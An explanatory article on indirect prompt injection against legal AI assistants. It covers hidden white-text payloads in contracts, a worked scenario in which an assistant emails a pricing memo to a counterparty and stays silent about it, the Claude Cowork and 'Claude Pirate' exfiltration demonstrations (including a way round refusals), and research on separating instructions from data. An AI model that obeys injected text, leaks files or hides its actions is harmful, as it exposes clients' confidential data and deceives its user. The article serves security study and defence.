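# Indirect prompt injection through contracts and retrieved documents in legal AI assistants

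## Legal AI assistants and the meaning of indirect prompt injection

A lawyer asks an AI assistant to review a contract that the other side drafted. The drafters have included an instruction to the assistant in the contract. The assistant follows the instruction, picks a confidential document from the lawyer's other files and sends it to the drafters.

Security researchers call this kind of attack indirect prompt injection. The case is hypothetical, but lawyers already give AI assistants contracts written by people whose interests conflict with their clients', and researchers have repeatedly made similar products leak private data.

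Such an assistant is built around a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. The model receives the developer's standing rules (the system prompt), the lawyer's request and the contract as one sequence of word pieces (tokens), called the context window. The model produces only text, but developers let it request actions from other software, such as opening a file or sending an email. Each such request is a tool call. A connector links the assistant to another service in this way. HUIT's *AI Connectors*, a guidance page from Harvard University's IT office, mentions email, calendars, files and cloud storage. Many assistants also have a retrieval step, which searches a store of documents and adds the passages it finds to the context window, so the model may read files that the lawyer never selected.

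### What legal assistants do at the end of 2026

Contract review is now an ordinary feature of office software. According to Microsoft's documentation, *Copilot for Legal*, the tool checks a contract against a playbook (a firm's written negotiating positions) and proposes edits in Word as tracked changes. The lawyer can accept or dismiss each edit, or accept them all with one button. The tool can also draw on web searches and on emails, documents and spreadsheets from across Microsoft 365, and it can start other tasks, including writing emails. Microsoft turns the legal plugin on by default in desktop Word, where Copilot automatically detects an open legal document.

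Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released a legal plugin in February 2026 and a Word add-in in April. The Next Web's *Anthropic brings Claude into Microsoft Word* reported that contract review came first among the add-in's suggested uses. In May the company added more than 20 connectors for legal work, which Anthropic's *Claude per il settore legale* (2026) describes. Several can act as well as read, including one for the file store Box that can create and update content, one for Docusign that can carry an agreement through to signature, and one for Datasite that can invite users into a virtual data room, the secure site where buyers of a company inspect its papers. Harvey, a specialist legal assistant, announced a similar range of links to Gmail, Google Drive, data rooms and the document management systems iManage and NetDocuments (Harvey, 2026).

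Assistants vary a good deal in what they may do without a person's approval. Harvey (2026) states in a help page on its Outlook connector that the assistant searches a mailbox only when the user asks, and that it can save a draft reply but never sends one unasked. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude for Outlook*, Claude's Outlook add-in does not request permission to send mail, so the user must click to send every draft. With either tool, the last step of the opening case could not happen by email unless the lawyer pressed the send button.

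Data can also leave by routes other than email. The security company PromptArmor points out in *Claude for Legal Risk* that Claude's legal plugin can use any connector the organization has enabled, including those that did not come with the plugin. A firm's exposure to data theft therefore depends at least as much on how it has set up its assistant as on which assistant it bought.

Vendors acknowledge the problem. Harvey calls email a common vector for prompt injection. Anthropic lists in-house legal teams in negotiations among the intended users of its Outlook add-in. But while the add-in is in beta, Anthropic advises against using it on mailboxes that hold privileged data, as lawyers' mailboxes typically do, unless the organization has suitable controls.

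### Definition and origin

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model do what an attacker wants instead of what its user or developer wants. It is indirect when the attacker places the text in material that the model reads for the user, such as a contract, an email or a web page. The passage containing the instruction is called the payload.

The attacker needs no account with the assistant and no access to the lawyer's computer, and the lawyer does nothing unusual. The attacker can hide the payload in white-on-white or tiny type, or write it as a visible clause in normal legal prose. In *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026) built test contracts with visible clauses that direct any automated reviewer to record a false answer. They also wrote a harmless counterpart that asks AI reviewers to include the agreement's effective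 date in their summaries. Both kinds of clause address a machine, but only the first is an attack, because it works against the reader's purpose. A definition based only on the addressee would miss this difference.

The term "prompt injection" comes from the software developer Simon Willison. In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted experiments with OpenAI's early model GPT-3. Goodside asked it to translate a text from English into French, but the text was an instruction to ignore that request and output a taunt. The model output the taunt, even when Goodside added a warning that the text might contain tricks. A day later Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the term by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack on databases. In SQL injection, a program builds a command by joining its own text to whatever a visitor typed into a form, so a visitor who types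 part of a command gets it executed. Programmers can prevent this by passing the command and the visitor's data to the database separately. Willison hoped for a similar solution in language models, but added in April 2023 that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with their current architecture.

Within days of prompt injection being named, strangers were steering a recruitment company's GPT-3 Twitter bot by tweeting instructions directly to it. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for attacks that plant instructions in material an application later fetches on somebody else's behalf. The researchers targeted Microsoft's Bing chatbot, code-completion tools and applications they had built themselves on GPT-4. Bing's sidebar in the Edge browser could read the page a user had open, and instructions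 on the page affected the model even where the user could not see them. The paper gave working examples but no success rates, so it showed that the attack was possible but not how often it would work. The researchers also anticipated an assistant that reads an email containing instructions, looks up personal data and emails that data out. A contract containing instructions could be used against a lawyer's assistant in the same way.

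### How it differs from neighbouring attacks

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions into the assistant. For example, a customer might get a shop's chatbot to break its rules, which harms the shop. When the injection is in a contract, the victim is the person using the assistant.

Jailbreaking means getting a model to produce material that its developer has forbidden, often by inventing a scenario in which no rules apply. Some writers count it as prompt injection, and Greshake and colleagues use the term broadly enough to include attempts to get around content restrictions. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, keeps the two apart because developers who confuse them conclude that the worst outcome is a vendor embarrassed by a napalm recipe, and so ignore prompt injection. The distinction is useful for law firms too. Forwarding a document is proper when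 the lawyer wants it, so a model that refused every forbidden request could still forward the wrong file to the wrong person.

In training-data poisoning, the attacker plants text in the data a model learns from, which changes the model for all its users. An injected contract does not change the model, and its payload acts only while it is in the context window, unless the assistant copies it into a memory that later sessions read. Greshake and colleagues described this form of persistence. They also observed that injection takes less skill and money than tampering with a model, and hardly any knowledge of how the model works. In a contract, the payload can be written as a clause, and a counterparty's lawyers draft clauses every day.

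The payload in an indirect prompt injection is written in ordinary language, whereas ordinary malware is code that a computer executes, typically because a program has a flaw or because someone opened the wrong attachment. The Word file that carries the payload can be free of macros and anything else a virus scanner looks for, and updating Word does not help. The effect is similar to that of malware, however. Greshake and colleagues argued that once a model is connected to tools, letting it process untrusted text is much like running a stranger's program.

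### Who can write what the assistant reads

Several groups of outsiders can put text in front of a legal assistant.

- The counterparty to a deal writes the contract, or half of it, along with schedules and covering documents. PromptArmor notes that such accompanying papers may get less scrutiny than the contract.
- An opposing party in litigation supplies court filings, letters and, in discovery, whole archives of documents.
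- Clients send in material as well, much of it written by others. A client may seem an unlikely attacker, but a firm that acts for one company usually holds the files of others.
- Strangers can reach the assistant by sending an email to a mailbox it searches, or by publishing a web page that turns up in its research.

A firm can defend against anonymous spammers by telling its assistant to skip mail from unknown senders, but the assistant can't skip a counterparty's contract. Heimann and colleagues, who work at the contract-review company Ivo, stress that in this setting the untrusted text is itself the input to the task.

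Stealing data through hostile text requires a system that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate outward. Willison named this combination the lethal trifecta. An assistant without access to private data has nothing worth stealing, and one without an outward channel can find a document but cannot send it to the attacker.

Legal work naturally combines private data with untrusted content, because the lawyer wants the other side's draft compared with the firm's own precedents and correspondence. The outward channel is therefore the condition a firm can most easily do without. Willison includes in this category any tool that can load an image from the web, and even a link that the assistant shows and the user clicks, so an assistant with no permission to send email may still meet all the conditions.

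### Distorted answers and stolen data

A payload in a contract can be written to distort the assistant's answer. PromptArmor gives the example of text that persuades the assistant to leave a limitation-of-liability clause out of its comments on the grounds that the clause is standard. The test contracts used by Heimann and colleagues all concern this harm. Their main review question is whether an agreement contains service-level commitments, such as guaranteed uptime, and the payloads push the model towards "no", no answer at all, or a source of the attacker's choosing. The attack requires no connectors or second document, so every assistant that reads contracts is a possible target. The client may sign worse terms as a result, though the lawyer can guard against this by reading the clause.

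Exfiltration, the transfer of private data to someone not entitled to it, requires the whole trifecta, so fewer installations are vulnerable to it. It is worse when it succeeds, because rereading the contract cannot undo the disclosure, and the leaked document may belong to a client who has nothing to do with the deal. The counterparty also has an obvious use for what it might obtain, such as a memo on the lowest price the client would accept.

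Some attacks fit neither description neatly. PromptArmor warns that injected text could redirect an e-signature request to the wrong signatory or place a fake support link in the assistant's reply. Paubox reported in *Hidden prompt attack in legal AI tool exposes risk to law firms* that a flaw in Vincent, the assistant on the vLex research platform, could have put a false login form on a lawyer's screen.

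### Demonstrations and confirmed incidents

Most of the evidence for data theft comes from researchers who attacked real products to report their weaknesses. Willison keeps a running list in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*. In a case added in January 2026, a user asked the email program Superhuman for a summary of recent mail, and a hostile message in that mail caused the assistant to send the content of dozens of other emails, some of them on legal matters, to an attacker's online form. Two other entries are closer to contract review, though neither involved a contract or a law firm. PromptArmor got Claude Cowork, the work assistant that hosts Anthropic's legal plugins, to upload a user's files to an attacker's account. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which also runs Microsoft's legal skills, could leak download links for a user's stored files.

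Vendors usually fix the specific vulnerability. Willison wrote that almost all the cases known by June 2025 had been fixed promptly, so the list does not show how many products are open to attack today. It does show the same weakness appearing in one new product after another over more than three years.

Few real attempts on legal readers are on record. *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) reports that a Connecticut court sanctioned a litigant in August 2026 for hiding white-on-white instructions to AI reviewers in court motions. The court does not use AI, according to the OECD's *Plaintiff Sanctioned for Attempted AI Prompt Injection in Connecticut Court* (2026), so there was no model for the instructions to affect.

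Heimann and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that there were few documented examples of contract attacks in the wild, which is why they planted their own. The strongest detector they tried, a Claude model with a prompt written for the task, flagged none of 683 commercial contracts from a working review service and none of 510 public ones. This is only weak evidence that contract attacks have been rare so far, because some of the commercial contracts date from as early as 2010, long before anyone had a reason to write for an AI reader.

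As of early December 2026, no law firm, regulator or major news outlet appears to have confirmed a theft of client documents through prompt injection. Firms have lost documents this year by older means. *Four Canadian Law Firms Hacked* (Bressler, 2026) quotes a Globe and Mail report that callers posing as the IT department got into four leading Canadian firms and took client files. Jones Day lost data on ten clients to a phishing attack, according to Cybersecurity Docket's *How a Data Theft Extortion Campaign is Gaining Access to Law Firm*. Weil, Gotshal & Manges confirmed that an intruder had uploaded a limited number of client documents to outside cloud storage, and its statement doesn't mention any AI tool.

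Thieves who can gain access with a phone call may have had little need for subtler methods. Some injection thefts may also have gone unnoticed, because an assistant that leaks a file does so under the lawyer's own login and with permissions the firm granted.

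## How a hidden instruction in a contract can send a document to an attacker

In this illustrative example, a manufacturer is negotiating a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) with a new supplier. The manufacturer's in-house lawyer uses an AI assistant that can send email, route documents for signature, and read the matter folder, where the company keeps its papers on the deal. The folder includes a memo stating the highest price the company would pay.

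### The attack in six steps

A buyer sends a supplier its standard NDA, and someone at the supplier returns the Word file with a few ordinary edits and a hidden instruction. The instruction describes sending the buyer's pricing documents to the supplier's lawyer as a routine part of an AI review. Whoever wrote it doesn't need to know the names of the buyer's files, because the model can match a general description to the files it finds.

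Next, the assistant runs software that extracts the text from the Word file in a form the model can read. This software copies the concealed passage along with the clauses on either side of it.

The lawyer then asks the assistant to compare the returned NDA with the company's standard terms and list the changes. The assistant opens the NDA and searches the matter folder for the standard terms, so it can access both the supplier's text and the pricing memo in the same session.

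The model then treats the hidden passage as part of its task, because models can't reliably tell text they should analyse from instructions they should follow. The attack often fails at this step. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering article from May 2026, reports results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, in which attacks on the model Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in roughly 0.1% of single attempts and in around 5–6% of cases after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. A supplier gets only a few attempts in one negotiation, but it may be able to buy the same assistant and practise on it.

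If the model does adopt the passage, it requests an email. The tool call looks like this in schematic form:

| Field | Value | Origin of the value |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Send email | A connector the company enabled |
| Recipient | The supplier's lawyer | The concealed passage |
| Subject and message | A short covering note about the NDA | The model |
| Attachment | The buyer's pricing memo | The matter folder |

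The attachment is the only thing wrong with the email. The request comes from an authorized account and has a valid address, so it passes the email service's checks. The recipient also looks normal, because the buyer writes to the supplier's lawyer throughout the negotiation.

Finally, the model gives the lawyer an accurate list of the supplier's edits and doesn't mention the email. The lawyer has received what they asked for and has little reason to look further. The activity log may not help either. Anthropic points out that attacks of this kind appear in logs only as successful, authorized actions.

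Each step depends on a condition that the buyer or its software vendor could change.

| Step | What must hold | One change that would stop the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Planting | The buyer works from the file the supplier returned | Retype the supplier's visible edits into the buyer's own copy |
| Text extraction | The software passes the concealed text to the model | Remove text that a reader of the page cannot see |
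| The lawyer's request | One session can reach both the NDA and confidential files | Review the NDA in a session with no access to other files |
| Adoption | The model treats the passage as part of its task | Use a model that ignores the passage, which no developer can guarantee |
| Tool call | The email leaves without anyone checking the attachment | Have a person open the attachment before approving the email |
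| Normal-looking answer | The lawyer does not learn of the email in time | Hold outgoing attachments for a while and notify the lawyer separately |

Some of these changes protect less than they seem to. Removing invisible text doesn't stop a supplier who writes the instruction as a visible clause, as Heimann and colleagues did in their test contracts. Limiting email to approved recipients would also fail here, because the supplier's lawyer would be on the list. The separate session works even if the model follows the passage completely, but it is less convenient because the lawyer has to supply the standard terms by hand.

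### Why the lawyer and the model see different documents

A Word file stores its text in short pieces, each with settings for colour, size and other features. Word applies these settings when a lawyer opens the NDA, so the supplier's instruction, written in white between clauses 7 and 8, appears as a little white space at most. Text extraction usually skips this step. A simple extractor keeps the characters and discards the settings, so the model receives the instruction between the two clauses with nothing to mark it as different.

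Text extracted from a PDF can also include words that a reader can't see. A PDF records which characters to draw and where to draw them, and an extractor collects the characters and works out a reading order. It may therefore pick up text beyond the edge of the page or underneath a picture.

White text and tiny type are the simplest ways to exploit this. *Indirect Prompt Injection* (2025), a blog post, demonstrates both in Microsoft Copilot. Its author put white text in font size 1 between the subtitle and the executive summary of a Word report, then asked Copilot for the key details. Copilot described falling revenue and profit, the opposite of what the visible report said. No data was stolen in this test, but it shows a commercial assistant reading text its user could not see and giving a plausible answer.

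People have tried the same technique on courts. The litigant in the Connecticut case used white 3-point type, according to SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026). Strange white spaces on the page gave it away, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Plaintiff busted trying to use AI prompt injection to win court case*. Jetstream Security's *A Court Just Fined Lawyers for Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that two lawyers in Brazil hid white-on-white text in a filing to a labour court, and the court's own AI detected it.

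*Indirect prompt injection*, an explanation by the security firm Citadelo that also uses a contract as its example, lists metadata, invisible document layers and images as other places to hide an instruction. Metadata, such as a file's title, author and keywords, reaches the model only if the assistant's software collects it, which varies by product. A contract under negotiation may also contain comments and tracked deletions, which remain in the file even when the lawyer has hidden them.

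Hidden text layers are harder to rule out because many have a legitimate purpose. When an office scans a signed contract, its software often adds an invisible layer of recognized text to make the scan searchable. An extractor that ignored all invisible text would get no text from such a file. But if someone alters that layer, the model reads text that differs from the page the lawyer sees.

A lawyer can see roughly what text the model receives by copying the whole document into a plain-text editor, which removes colour and font size. This reveals white text and tiny type, though it can miss metadata and some hidden layers. Some assistants give the model images of the pages, which leave out anything the page doesn't show. For the same reason, developers can defend against hidden text by running text recognition on page images.

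### How the example maps onto Claude for Legal

The security vendor PromptArmor analyzed Claude for Legal, Anthropic's legal plugin, and described two ways the plugin could send a document to an attacker. The analysis is a threat model, a structured account of what could go wrong, and does not report an actual attack.

The plugin combines connectors with skills, which are written procedures that Claude follows for particular tasks. Some skills read from sensitive sources such as Gmail, the file stores Box and Egnyte, or a contract database. If the assistant can also write to a connected service, injected text could get it to put privileged content where the attacker can see it. PromptArmor gives the skills for meeting briefings and vendor checks as examples. The worked example uses email, but a folder that the buyer shares with the supplier would work equally well for the attacker.

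The other way a document can reach an attacker is through an e-signature request. Services such as Docusign send documents in an "envelope", a package that lists the files and their signers. Docusign (2026) announced in February that users of Claude Cowork, which hosts the plugin, could create and send agreements with plain-language prompts. According to PromptArmor, hostile text could divert an envelope by influencing the signer's email address, the signing order or the choice of document. PromptArmor's main concern is the binding signature, but a diverted envelope also discloses its contents, because signers need to read what they sign.

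Hostile text could take effect in *signature-request*, the Anthropic skill that handles these requests. The lawyer can describe a document, for example as an agreement finalized the day before, and leave Claude to find the file. Claude then goes through a seven-item checklist that includes missing exhibits, company names and internal approvals. It gathers the signers' names and email addresses, asks who should receive a copy of the signed document, creates the envelope and sends it. The checklist doesn't require anyone to confirm the email addresses with a trusted source. In the worked example, the hidden passage could supply a false address or steer Claude towards the pricing memo.

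Whether such an envelope would leave the company depends largely on the company's approval settings, since administrators can require a person to approve individual connector actions. Anthropic has also written safeguards into the legal plugins it released in May, and promises "explicit gates before anything is filed, sent, or relied on" in the documentation. But a gate that exists only as text in a skill is one more instruction to the model, and an injection that has misled the model might also cause it to skip the gate. An approval that the surrounding software enforces doesn't have this weakness.

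### The Claude Cowork demonstration

The public demonstration closest to the worked example dates from January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes a user who connects the assistant to a folder of confidential property papers, including appraisals and loan estimates, and uploads a Word file disguised as a skill for real-estate work. The file contains a passage concealed in white 1-point type, with line spacing of 0.1 so that it takes up almost no room.

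When the user asked Cowork to analyse the papers with this skill, Claude read the hidden passage and ran a command it contained. The command uploaded the largest available file to the attacker's account. This file was a loan estimate with financial figures and partial US social security numbers. Cowork never asked for human approval.

To guard against this kind of theft, Cowork ran Claude's code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer closed off from most of the user's real one, and blocked connections to almost all internet addresses. One address it allowed was Anthropic's own programming interface (API), which Cowork needed to function. The hidden passage included the attacker's API key, the code that identifies an account, so the loan estimate went through the allowed address to the attacker's account.

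PromptArmor showed this attack on Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model that resists injection better, leaked customer records by the same route after a user uploaded a malicious integration guide while building an AI tool. PromptArmor published no success rates, so the tests show that both models could fail but not how often. Anthropic has since replaced both with newer models.

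Security researcher Johann Rehberger had already found the upload route in Claude's ordinary chat product before Cowork existed, and described it in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*. In that demonstration, a user asked Claude to summarize a hostile document, and Claude copied the user's most recent conversation into a file and uploaded it to Rehberger's account. The attack worked on the first try, but Claude then refused it for some time, apparently because an API key in plain view looked suspicious. Rehberger eventually got past the refusals by surrounding the request with harmless code.

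Rehberger reported the problem to Anthropic on October 25, 2025. The company closed the report an hour later as out of scope, then said on October 30 that this had been a mistake and that it does accept reports of data theft. The route was still open when PromptArmor tested Cowork in January.

### Anthropic's fix and the present state of Cowork

Anthropic at first stressed that users should monitor what the assistant does, then confirmed plans to update the virtual machine (Apostol, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*). According to the company's May article, the fix was a proxy, a program that network traffic has to pass through, inside the virtual machine. It let requests through to Anthropic's API only if they carried the session's own credential, so it rejected an attacker's key. Rehberger had recommended much the same restriction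 in October.

Anthropic concluded from the case that approving any address also approves everything someone can do there, including uploading files to a stranger's account. The company had thought of its list of approved addresses as a list of safe destinations.

The fix was narrow. Pluto Security's outside examination of the product, *Inside Claude Cowork*, found that the proxy inspected only traffic to Anthropic's API and let connections to GitHub and other software repositories through uninspected. Rehberger had warned that other approved addresses might permit similar uploads. A later leak used a different tool. *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (Willison, 2026) describes a weakness that Ayush Paul found in the way Claude's chat product fetches web pages.

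Cowork's design has since changed again. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* says that tasks now run in temporary environments on Anthropic's servers. This change reached new desktop tasks on the Pro and Max plans on October 6, 2026. Claude reaches the user's computer through the desktop app and can open only the folders the user has connected. The guide doesn't mention the API key check, so it is unclear whether the May fix carried over in the same form. It does describe training against malicious instructions, scanning of untrusted content and a choice of approval modes. Even so, Anthropic describes the chance of an attack as "still non-zero" and advises against giving Cowork access to sensitive local files such as financial documents.

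### How close the demonstrations come to a contract

PromptArmor's Cowork test differs from the NDA example because the harmful instruction was in a skill, which is a set of instructions that the user had asked Claude to follow. Claude was right to follow the rest of the file, but it mistakenly followed the harmful part too. A contract is material to analyze, so the model has more reason to disregard any instructions inside it.

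PromptArmor states that the injection could come from any source, including a regular document. This is plausible, but both of its published tests used files that a user would want Claude to follow (a skill and an integration guide). Rehberger's demonstration is better evidence for this claim because the user asked only for a summary, but it extracted a past conversation rather than a confidential file from a folder.

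The closest demonstration in a legal product is a fake login form in vLex's assistant Vincent. Paubox reports that researchers hid text in a legal document that a user would upload for analysis, and that the text made Vincent output web page code, which the user's browser displayed as a form over the chat window. A lawyer who typed a password into the form could have given the attacker access to case files, whereas the Cowork upload happened without any further mistake by the user.

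As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public demonstration of a real contract causing a legal AI assistant to send out a confidential document. Heimann and colleagues worked with real contracts, but they tested screening software, not whether an assistant with access to a client's files would send one out.

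## Why a language model cannot reliably separate data from instructions

In the example of the supplier's NDA, the attack works only if the model takes a passage in the supplier's document as part of its own task. Developers have tried to prevent this since 2022. They have made it much rarer, but nobody has ruled it out in the way database programmers ruled out SQL injection. The usual explanation rests on five premises:

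1. The developer's rules, the lawyer's request and the contract reach the model as one sequence of tokens.
2. The labels that mark off each part are cues the model has learned to heed, and nothing forces it to heed them.
3. An assistant that reviews contracts has to understand the directives in them.
4. A boundary that a model learns from examples has errors.
5. An attacker can search for those errors.

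These premises imply only that an attacker who keeps trying can expect to find text that works, and that any one hostile contract may still have a very small chance of success.

### Why the cure for SQL injection doesn't carry over

SQL injection works because a program joins a visitor's text to its own command, and programmers prevent it with a parameterised query. Suppose a law firm's website lets visitors search for a lawyer by surname. The program sends the command with an empty slot for the surname, and the database interprets the command before the visitor's text goes into the slot. The text can't change the command, so if a visitor types SQL, the database searches for it as a surname.

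This protection doesn't require the database to detect hostile text, so it works even against input nobody has thought of yet, and repeated attempts don't weaken it.

Language models have no separate slot for data. Developers send the system prompt, the request and the document in separate fields, but the provider's software joins them into one sequence with markers between them, and the model calculates the next token from the whole sequence. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that comparing the two is dangerous for this reason. Security staff who know SQL injection may expect a similar cure, and David C thinks there may never be one. Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, attacks peaked around 2010, and a decade of breaches led to better defaults. The article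 warns of a similar wave of breaches if developers build language models into most software without planning for injection.

Today's mainstream assistants receive instructions and data in a single sequence, but a model can still learn to tell them apart. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of the model Llama 3.1 8B, the numbers it computes as it processes text. After several layers, the classifiers could reliably tell instruction tokens from data tokens. An ordinary model therefore does distinguish the two, but it has to infer the distinction from context, whereas a database receives it from the program.

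### What role labels do

The markers between the parts carry role labels such as "system", "user" or "tool". The "tool" label is for material that software has fetched. The provider's software inserts the markers, so a supplier can't type a genuine one into a Word file. The label on a contract is therefore normally correct.

How a model treats a role label depends on its training. Text labeled as tool output has to influence the model's output, or the model could not summarize it, and nothing in the computation limits that influence to the summary. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes role labels, delimiters and written warnings as useful engineering practices that do not create a hard security boundary.

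A warning in the system prompt can fail even when nobody is attacking. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a simulated email program running on Phi-3-medium, a fairly small Microsoft model. The system prompt told the model never to act on requests in emails, and the user asked only for a summary. One email, about a team-building event, asked the recipient to send a confirmation, and the model requested the tool call that would send it.

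Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that four open models relied more on the wording of a text than on its role label when the two disagreed. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in different role labels and trained classifiers to identify the label from the model's activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. The researchers then took 200 real conversations and relabelled the users' messages as tool output without changing the wording. The classifiers still put the probability of user text at 76–88% on average, and that of tool output at no more than 20%.

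The same paper links this confusion to successful attacks. The researchers framed one fixed command to upload a private file in 212 ways, and placed these versions in web pages that an assistant had to summarize. Some framings simply stated that the following text came from the user. Across 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group where the classifiers rated the command least like user text, and 70% of the time in the group where they rated it most like user text.

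This is good evidence that wording can override a label, at least in models with 20 to 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns). Ye and colleagues leave larger models to future work. Outsiders can't run these classifiers on the closed models behind most legal assistants, because the method requires access to a model's internal activations.

### Contracts are full of directives

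The simple defence of deleting every command from a document before the model reads it would remove most of a contract. An NDA includes commands for the recipient to return confidential papers, give notice of a court order and send letters to a particular address. An assistant has to work out who must do what, and by when, before it can report these terms.

A reader can understand a directive without obeying it, as lawyers do when they review clauses that order somebody to send documents. The need to understand directives rules out an easy defence, but a better one may still be possible.

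A model also can't reliably identify an injection by whom the text addresses, since a harmless clause can address AI reviewers and an injected one can describe a "review procedure" without addressing anyone.

Sometimes a lawyer wants the assistant to act on what a contract says. If the lawyer asks for a termination notice that follows clause 12, the assistant should take the address, deadline and form of delivery from that clause. A rule against ever acting on a document's text would make this impossible.

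An attacker can exploit that kind of reliance without writing an instruction. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes attacks that cause a model to mistake untrusted data for trusted data. In legal work, the untrusted data could be a false notice address formatted like an entry from the firm's contact records. The attacker imitates the separators that an application puts between pieces of data. A near match may be enough, because the model interprets separators by likelihood. The attacks often succeeded even against defences that work well against injected instructions. Even if a model separated instructions from data perfectly, it would still need a way to tell which data to trust.

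### How researchers measure separation

To find out how often a learned boundary fails, researchers need a definition of success. The one in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* treats a model *g* as a function with two inputs, an instruction *s* and data *d*. The researcher adds a probe *x*, a short unrelated task, to one input or the other. The separation score is:

sep(*g*) = E[ D( *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) ) ]

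The first term inside D is the model's probability distribution over outputs when the probe is in the data, and the second is its distribution when the probe is in the instruction. D measures how much the two differ, and E averages that difference over many combinations of instruction, data and probe. A model that just joined its two inputs would behave identically in both cases and score zero.

Nobody can calculate this exactly, because a model has too many possible outputs. Zverev and colleagues therefore chose probes with a one-word answer that is very unlikely to appear otherwise. In one test, the instruction asks whether a text about a product launch is positive or negative, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If the word "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the question about crows. The practical score is then a simple fraction:

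separation score = (probes executed in the instruction but not in the data) ÷ (probes executed in the instruction)

Suppose a researcher tries 100 probes, and the model executes 80 of them when they are in the instruction. It still executes 20 of those 80 when they are moved into the data. The score is the share of the 80 that it does not execute in the data, which is 60 ÷ 80, or 75%. The other 20 probes are excluded because a model that can't answer a question anywhere will leave it unanswered in the data whether or not it separates data from instructions. The share executed in the instruction, here 80%, is a rough measure of usefulness, which the paper calls utility.

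The researchers built 9,160 such tests, known as SEP, and ran them on nine models from 2023 and 2024, so the results are now dated. They also tried three remedies: better-worded prompts, a string of tokens optimized by a program for the purpose, and fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples).

| Method | Separation, average of seven open models | Utility, same models | Separation, GPT-4 | Utility, GPT-4 |
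|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 37.5% | 67.8% | 20.8% | 83.3% |
| Best prompt | 52.6% | 62.3% | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Optimized tokens | 44.7% | 69.9% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Fine-tuning | 95.5% | 50.0% | Not tested | Not tested |

The scores in the first row are low partly because the researchers put the data in the user's turn, where developers train models to follow requests. GPT-4 improved a lot when a better prompt told it which part was data and which was instructions, though it had also helped to write the tests, which may have favoured it. Even at 95.3%, it executed several hundred probes that it should have treated as data. Fine-tuning the open models achieved similar separation, but they then carried out only half of the probes they were supposed to execute.

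Larger models were no better at separating data from instructions. Within a model family, the smaller or older model often scored higher, possibly because it struggled to do both tasks at once. Zverev and colleagues conjectured that scale alone would not solve the problem and that developers would have to work on separation directly, which they have since done.

A separation score is weak evidence of how well a model resists attacks, because the probes are harmless questions and nobody revised them until they worked. Some later work adds hostile framing to the tests. *SecOPD* (2026), which proposes a training method against adaptive attacks, also runs each SEP item in six fixed variants. These differ in how they disguise the injected task and whether it comes before or after the genuine data. A high score still shows only that a model can handle those six variants.

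### Training a model to respect the boundary

The instruction hierarchy, which Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024, ranks sources of text by authority. The developer's system prompt ranks above the user's messages, which rank above documents and other tool output. The model may use information from documents and tool output but should not follow instructions in them. Developers fine-tune the model on examples in which instructions from different ranks conflict. Most large providers now rely on some version of this idea, but Ye and colleagues cite studies in which moving an instruction from one role to another often left the output unchanged.

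StruQ, from the same year, uses special tokens to separate the instruction block from the data block, and fine-tunes models to follow only the instructions in the instruction block. Its evaluation tested whether an attacker could make the model output a fixed phrase instead of the answer to the user's task.

SecAlign trains a model on pairs of answers to the same injected prompt, one following the user's request and the other following the injected instructions. Training makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely. Meta SecAlign, a later version for assistants that use tools, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office tasks such as handling email and calendars.

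All these methods teach by example. If the examples include many attacks, the model may learn what attacks tend to look like without learning to track where text came from. The two abilities produce the same result on familiar attacks but not on new ones. More examples don't necessarily help, since a large collection can turn out to be one attack in many slightly different forms. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports on research in which training on more attacks left assistants easier to hijack.

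### Building the boundary into the model

ASIDE changes the model's structure so that it doesn't have to infer which text is data. A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. In an ordinary model, the word "send" has the same embedding in the lawyer's request as in the supplier's contract. With ASIDE, the surrounding software marks which tokens are data, and the model rotates their embeddings by 90 degrees, taking the numbers in pairs and treating each pair as the coordinates of a point. This adds no new parameters, and a short round of fine-tuning trains the model to use the difference. A supplier can't undo the rotation by writing anything in the document.

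Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six open models with ordinary examples and no attacks. ASIDE, which rotates the embeddings of data tokens, raised separation scores by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points over conventional models with the same training, with about the same utility in most cases. Classifiers could tell data from instructions perfectly from the first layer. When the researchers gave injected tokens the embeddings of instructions, the model executed the injections almost twice as often, so the rotation itself provided at least part of the protection.

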